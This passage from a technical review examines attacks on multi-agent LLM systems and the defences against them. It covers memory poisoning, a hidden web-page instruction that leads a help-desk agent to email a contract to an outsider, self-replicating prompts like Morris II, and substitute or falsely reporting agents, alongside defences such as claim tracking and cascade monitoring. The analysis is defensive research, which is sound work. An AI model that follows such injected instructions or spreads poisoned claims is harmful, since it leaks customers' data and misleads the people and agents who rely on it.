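| Preferring reliable sources during retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Checking consistency before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Preferring reliable sources helped mainly against attacks that need several entries, probably because losing a single entry was enough to break the attack. None of these defences reduced accuracy on clean tasks by more than about a percentage point.

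Karunanidhi's results show why source labels are hard to use well. His own product, an open-source memory system called Aegis, ranks each entry by a weighted sum. Leaving out three other terms, the score is

score = *a* × (similarity to the question) + *b* × (trust in the source),

where trust is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A false entry from an untrusted source beats a genuine one if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7*b*/*a*. At the product's default settings (*a* = 0.60, *b* = 0.15), that limit is 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the labels made almost no difference, and accuracy was 31.7%.

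Raising *b* to 0.35 and lowering *a* to 0.45 moves the limit to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, but the new settings can rank useful entries below less relevant ones. An untrusted but correct entry with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. A trusted entry that barely relates to the question, with a similarity of 0.40, scores 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.425 and ranks higher.

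In a test without an attack, Karunanidhi labelled the entries that contained the correct answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of those entries reached the model. He suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, but has not built or tested this. The results are more convincing because they reflect badly on his own product, though they come from one memory system and one large model.

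Aegis's labels would not distinguish the altered agent from the four unaltered ones in Ju and colleagues' chat room, because Aegis treats anything written by another agent as untrusted. A system that trusted the unaltered agents more would give a false claim more trust as soon as one of them repeated it.

Some newer designs therefore keep each claim labeled with its original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives each entry the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, and keeps the source score when another agent passes the claim on. Confident wording therefore cannot raise a claim's score above that of its source.

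*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that fixes each memory entry's origin when the entry is written and blocks certain consequential actions that depend on untrusted origins, such as sending data to an address that an attacker supplied. The attack success rate was 0% with the defence and 51% to 61% without it, with up to eight other sessions between the attack and its intended effect. The defence also blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence. The attack figures measure harmful actions, so they don't show that the defence would stop an agent from telling a customer the wrong deadline.

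### Quarantine and expiry

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a system that quarantines untrusted memory entries and lets the surrounding software control which ones are promoted to trusted memory. Trusted memory contains only structured entries with little authority over the agent, which limits both what an attacker can store and what the agent can usefully remember.

How well a quarantine works depends on the check that releases entries from it. Gao and colleagues' consistency check, which also acts before an entry becomes usable, worked well against single harmful entries. Karunanidhi's content filter caught 83.2% of a set of hidden instructions but accepted all 360 of his false memories. These were ordinary sentences with a wrong detail, such as the number of playlists a user has, so a filter could not detect them without access to the right answer.

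A model that judges its own memories can also reject or accept too many of them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used the agent's model to help score the trustworthiness of each new entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were malicious. They did not run this defence on Llama 3.1 8B, so the results do not show how a small model would score entries.

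Ju and colleagues propose "guardian" agents that compare claims with outside sources, but did not test them. The help desk could apply the same idea with less risk. It would accept a note about company policy only if the note quotes the relevant document and a program finds the quotation there. A note with the false deadline would then stay in quarantine unless somebody had also altered the document.

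If the company later discovers an altered agent, it will need to find what that agent wrote. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records the author of each entry and every later change, so an operator can isolate one agent's entries. The company would also have to trace the notes that other agents based on those entries, since the writer agent's copy of the false deadline would list the writer, not the altered agent, as its author.

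There is less evidence for making memory entries expire. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues reduced the trust in each entry as it aged, expecting poisoned entries to fade, but this removed nothing in either of their tests. In one test, the memory was empty, and in the other, every accepted entry had started with the highest score. Gao and colleagues leave expiry to future work. Expiry could help against a poisoned entry that stays unused for months until a relevant task comes up, but it would discard correct notes at the same rate. It would do little against an altered agent that is still running, because that agent can write the false deadline to memory again.

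## Deliberate attacks on agent pipelines

An attacker can turn one agent against the others through text that the agent reads during an ordinary task, without altering its weights or poisoning its memory. This can work because the agent's next message goes to agents that treat it as trustworthy.

### How an attack passes from one agent to the next

In the example of the customer whose March invoice shows the wrong address, the researcher checks her website, where an attacker has hidden a sentence asking for a copy of her contract to be sent to an outside address. The researcher has no email tool, so it can't send anything, but it may write in its notes that the customer wants the contract sent there. If it does, the writer sees the request where the researcher's findings always appear, with nothing to show that it came from a web page, so it attaches the contract and calls the email tool.

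When the researcher rewrites the injected request in its notes, it also removes signs that might have exposed the attack, such as odd wording or hidden formatting. An injection detector might flag the web page but would be unlikely to flag the notes. If the researcher repeats the request 30% of the time and the writer acts on it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 15% of the time, even though the writer never opens the page.

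A model may also be more likely to follow a malicious instruction from another agent than one from a web page. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that models that resisted a direct injection carried out the same instruction when another agent sent it, as cited by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A company that tests its writer only on malicious web pages could therefore underestimate the danger.

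### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-replicating prompt contains a harmful instruction and an instruction to repeat the whole prompt in the model's output, so the next model that reads the output receives both. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) described how such prompts spread between agents in one system. Morris II, also demonstrated in 2024, spread between email assistants. An assistant that read an infected email copied the prompt into its own messages, which other people's assistants then read.

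Such a prompt keeps spreading if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose the help desk's writer sends two emails a day to customers whose own assistants read and answer email. If each email has a 40% chance of infecting the assistant that reads it, one infected help desk infects an average of 0.8 others a day, and at 60% it infects 1.2. Limiting the writer to addresses on record would not stop this, because the infected reply goes to the right customer.

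Small models could be better or worse than large ones at spreading a self-replicating prompt. They may follow the hidden instruction more readily, but they may also garble the copy or leave part of it out. Bappy et al. and Xie et al. both tested attacks that pass between agents, but neither used self-replicating prompts, so their results cannot settle the question.

### Three boundaries and four attacks

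In August 2026, Bappy and colleagues described three boundaries that agent frameworks usually leave unchecked. The content boundary separates retrieved data from instructions. The delegation boundary separates the plan one agent announces from the steps the others carry out. At the help desk, nothing makes the writer wait for the researcher to look up the contract. The identity boundary separates an agent from any other process that answers in its place. If the researcher timed out and an attacker's program answered the second request, the writer would accept the program's notes as the researcher's.

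One study based four attacks on 147 recorded agent runs from a benchmark called TRAIL, none of them under attack. It classified 452 of the 836 errors in these runs as ones an attacker could deliberately provoke. However, the errors are only loosely linked to the attacks. One of the study's examples of prompt injection is an agent that claimed to have done a search it never ran, which involves no injected instruction. Signs of agent substitution were most common in a set of runs with only one agent.

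The experiment used a pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. The pipeline ran on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Attack | Boundary | What counted as success | Success rate on the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | Content | The text passes through at least two handovers unflagged | 61–72% |
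| A false result or fake approval from one agent | Delegation | The orchestrator accepts it without checking | 79–83% |
| A false signal that the task is finished | Delegation | The agents carry out less than half the plan | 81–86% |
| A substitute agent | Identity | Later agents accept its output and pass it on | 76–78% |

The pipeline seldom recovered from a successful attack. The best recovery rate was 22%, for Claude with substitute agents, and every model's rate was below 10% for hidden instructions and false completion signals. Hidden instructions and false results typically passed through four to six handovers. False completion signals passed through fewer than two because they cancelled the later steps, which could include the review.

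The paper calls hidden instructions the most effective attack. They had the lowest success rates in the table but caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 80% without an attack. The number of runs is also unclear, because the paper reports 20 tasks and 1,080 attack runs, but 20 tasks would give only 720. Thirty tasks would account for both the 1,080 attack runs and the 90 runs without an attack. Each model's rate for an attack is therefore based on 60 or 90 runs, with a margin of error of roughly 7 to 12 points.

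### Whether the architecture or the model decides

Bappy and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the pipeline's architecture, not the model's capability, because, they say, success rates varied by at most 7 points between models but by 25 points between attacks. But their rates for hidden instructions ranged from 61% to 72%, a spread of 11 points. The 25-point figure is the gap between the lowest rate for hidden instructions and the highest for false completion signals, so it applies to a single model only if that model had both rates. The attacks also had different definitions of success, which could explain some of the gap.

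A bigger problem is that every run used the same architecture. To show that missing checks cause the vulnerability, the researchers would have had to add the checks and measure the difference. Their formula equates an attack's chance of success with the probability that a message violates a boundary, and they point out that it has no term for the model. But the models write most of the messages, so changing the model can change that probability.

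The study leaves the risk for small models unknown, because Kimi K2.5 is far above 10B parameters and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of the other two models. An 8B model might accept more malicious messages, as small models did in the web-page injection test, and 8B reviewers might recover less often than Claude did. But weak agents might lose the attacker's instruction before it passed through four handovers. GPT-5-mini had both the highest accuracy without an attack and the highest attack success, which suggests that following instructions well can help an attacker.

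A useful test would run the same pipeline on several sizes of one model family, with and without checks at each boundary. It would also need to report how many ordinary tasks each version completed.

### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues provide better evidence on architecture because they compared teams of three or four agents across six frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT, agents work in a chain. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a central agent directs the workers, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a shared conversation. The March 2026 paper does not name the model the agents used, so its results cannot count as evidence about small models either.

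The researchers describe three weaknesses, including cascade amplification, in which a small error spreads through a team of agents. They first imitated an accidental error by placing an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five frameworks, and an average of 89% had in LangChain, even though the teams included reviewers.

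Topological fragility means that the damage depends on where the error enters. The infection rate was 100% in both CrewAI and LangGraph when the error started with the central agent, compared with 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph when it started with a worker. The planner is the closest thing the help desk has to a central agent. It reads customers' messages directly, so an outsider can reach the most influential agent by sending a message.

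Consensus inertia means that an error becomes harder to correct as more work builds on it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers used a measure that would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones. They counted the rounds of false text that had accumulated before a correction, and found 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6.

In the attack experiments, the researchers inserted one false claim as an ordinary message. When stated plainly, the claim rarely reached the final result, except in MetaGPT's calculation tasks, where it did so 46.7% of the time. When the same claim was presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, the attack succeeded 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a central agent, so the layout alone does not explain the difference. If all six frameworks ran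 on the same model, how each one passes on messages must matter a great deal.

### Tracking every claim

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents and leaves the workflow unchanged. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain. The fast mode forwards these with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all against outside evidence.

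The researchers tested the defence in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and report that it prevented a false final result in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the fast mode's average over all attacks, a third of which were the plain claims that mostly failed even without the defence. The third column of the table excludes those claims, using averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

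| Defence | False result prevented, all attacks | Disguised attacks only | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 32% | 2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 6% | 13,212 | 101 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 86% | 20,789 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 90% | 30,947 | 179 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 56,314 | 215 |

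Self-review had almost no effect. Claim tracking remained effective against disguised attacks, though it was less reliable in LangGraph. When the false claim was presented as company policy there, the fast mode protected 58% of runs overall and only 20% of the data-analysis tasks.

The overhead is high for a company that chose small models to save money. The fast mode used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended team and took more than three times as long. The strict mode used almost eight times as many tokens. These ratios are approximate because the undefended figures come from a separate test.

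When the researchers let the strict mode detect false claims but not block them, it prevented only 3% of false results. Blocking also has to leave the agents able to finish their work. AGrail, a competing defence that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, prevented 79% of false results, but only 11% of its runs ended with the task safely completed, compared with 88% for the fast mode.

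In this defence, DeBERTa-v3-small, a text classifier with far fewer parameters than the language models in most agent systems, first compares claims with the record. In a test on human-labelled claims, it wrongly approved 2.3% of the unsupported ones, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These percentages fit a test of only 52 claims, in which the classifier approved one of 44 unsupported claims and GPT-4o-mini approved nine. The classifier also seems to have recognised only four of the eight supported claims. This caution suits a first check if something else examines the claims it does not approve.

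The attacks were fixed in advance, so these results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it. At the help desk, a new claim about where to send a contract would probably not contradict anything in the record, so the fast mode would forward it. The stricter modes could catch it only by checking it against the company's own customer data.

### Measuring harm beyond the attacked agent

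Success rates do not show how much an attack changes the agents it did not target. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, proposed a measure for this in May 2026. As in the REPA tests, they ran each request twice, this time with an attack in one of the runs, and scored how far each agent's output differed. Local harm is the total for the attacked agents. Global harm is the total for all agents, including the attacked ones, and

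harm amplification = global harm / local harm.

Their test system had seven finance agents that handled tasks such as bank transfers, with a final step that approved or rejected each action. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. The researchers tested four kinds of attack, each in three scenarios with 100 requests. The table shows the averages without a defence. Impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 for how badly the whole run went wrong.

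| Attack | Success rate | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered agent | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several agents altered together | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

Attacks on one agent had by far the highest amplification but the lowest global harm and impact. Amplification is a ratio, so it can be large because its denominator is small. Suppose one attack changes the help desk researcher's notes by 0.05 and the other agents' outputs by 0.15 in total. Global harm is 0.20 and amplification is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. A cruder attack changes the notes by 0.60 and the other outputs by 0.60, so global harm is 1.20, six times as much, but amplification is only 2. The ratio is also sensitive to scoring errors.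 If the observer scored the first attack's change to the notes as 0.02, amplification would rise to 0.17 / 0.02 = 8.5.

Global harm minus local harm is 0.65 for attacks on one agent and 0.34 to 0.44 for the others. More change therefore occurred outside the target when one agent was attacked, so the small denominator does not explain the whole result. But attacks on one agent also leave more agents outside the target to add to the total. Some of the change may be chance variation, since a model can word its answer differently each time. Comparing two normal runs would show how much.

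The amplification ratio can also make a defence look better or worse than it is. Rahman and colleagues tested IntegrityGuard, a model that compares each agent's output with its task and tool results before passing it on. When the attack altered a stock price, IntegrityGuard cut the attack's success rate from 44% to 6% and amplification from 3.4 to 1.5. Global harm stayed at 0.55, and the ratio fell only because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. The score may also count some of the defence's interventions as harm, because a blocked message differs from the normal run.

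IntegrityGuard reduced attack success rates more than any other defence tested. Average success fell to between 5% and 25% across the four kinds of attack, compared with 57% to 69% with repeated warnings in the prompt. But with IntegrityGuard, the system handled only 60% to 88% of harmless requests properly, compared with 97% to 100% without a defence. IntegrityGuard was also much weaker against attacks that lowered a customer's risk rating, half of which still succeeded. The agents that approve a transfer rely on that rating, just as the help desk's writer relies on the researcher's notes.

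### Watching for a spreading influence

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, look for the pattern of a spreading attack rather than judging whether any single message is harmful. Their system monitors four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results and the agents' actions. For each pair of agents, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict the other's next behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts.

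These estimates form a grid of numbers, which the system summarises by its two largest singular values, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. They measure the strength of the main pattern of influence and of the next strongest. The system issues an early warning only if *λ*₁, the sum *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ and the ratio *λ*₂/*λ*₁ all rise. If the values go from 1.0 and 0.3 to 1.4 and 0.7, the ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the system issues a warning. If they go to 2.0 and 0.4 instead, the agents are busier but the ratio falls to 0.2, so the system issues no warning. After a warning, the system runs further checks to decide whether to report a cascade and to trace where it began.

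Venkatesh and colleagues report that CASPIAN detected cascades earlier and more accurately than message filters and model judges, while adding less than 1% to the running time. It could suit long tasks with many agents. At the help desk, however, a malicious request needs only one handover, from the researcher to the writer, before the email goes out, which leaves little time for a pattern to form. A false completion signal might also escape notice because it stops messages instead of spreading them. A true but urgent notice could spread through a team much like a false one, so an operator would still have to check what the agents were repeating.

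### Where to put the defences

Message checks, permissions and independent verification stop different parts of an attack. Suppose 100 malicious notes reach the writer, 60 asking it to email a stranger and 40 giving it false information for a genuine customer. A message check that catches 85% of each kind lets through 9 requests to email a stranger and 6 notes with false information. A rule that allows email only to the address on record stops all 60 requests but none of the false information. Using both leaves the 6 notes with false information. Code could catch many of those by comparing the amounts, dates and contract numbers in the reply with the customer's record.

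The permission rule and the comparison with the record work as well with a 4B writer model as with a much larger one, because neither depends on the writer's judgement. Message checks do depend on the model that performs them, so that model should be different from the one the agents run on.

Bappy and colleagues recommend giving agents cryptographic credentials and requiring several agents to agree on a plan. Credentials would keep out a substitute researcher agent, but the real one could still sign notes it had copied from a malicious page. Requiring agreement helps only if the agents have separate sources.

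They also recommend checking that the agents carry out the announced plan, which ordinary code can do with little computation. The mail server could block any reply about a contract unless the log shows that the researcher looked the contract up. A false completion signal would then leave the customer waiting for an answer, but it could not make the writer send one without the lookup.
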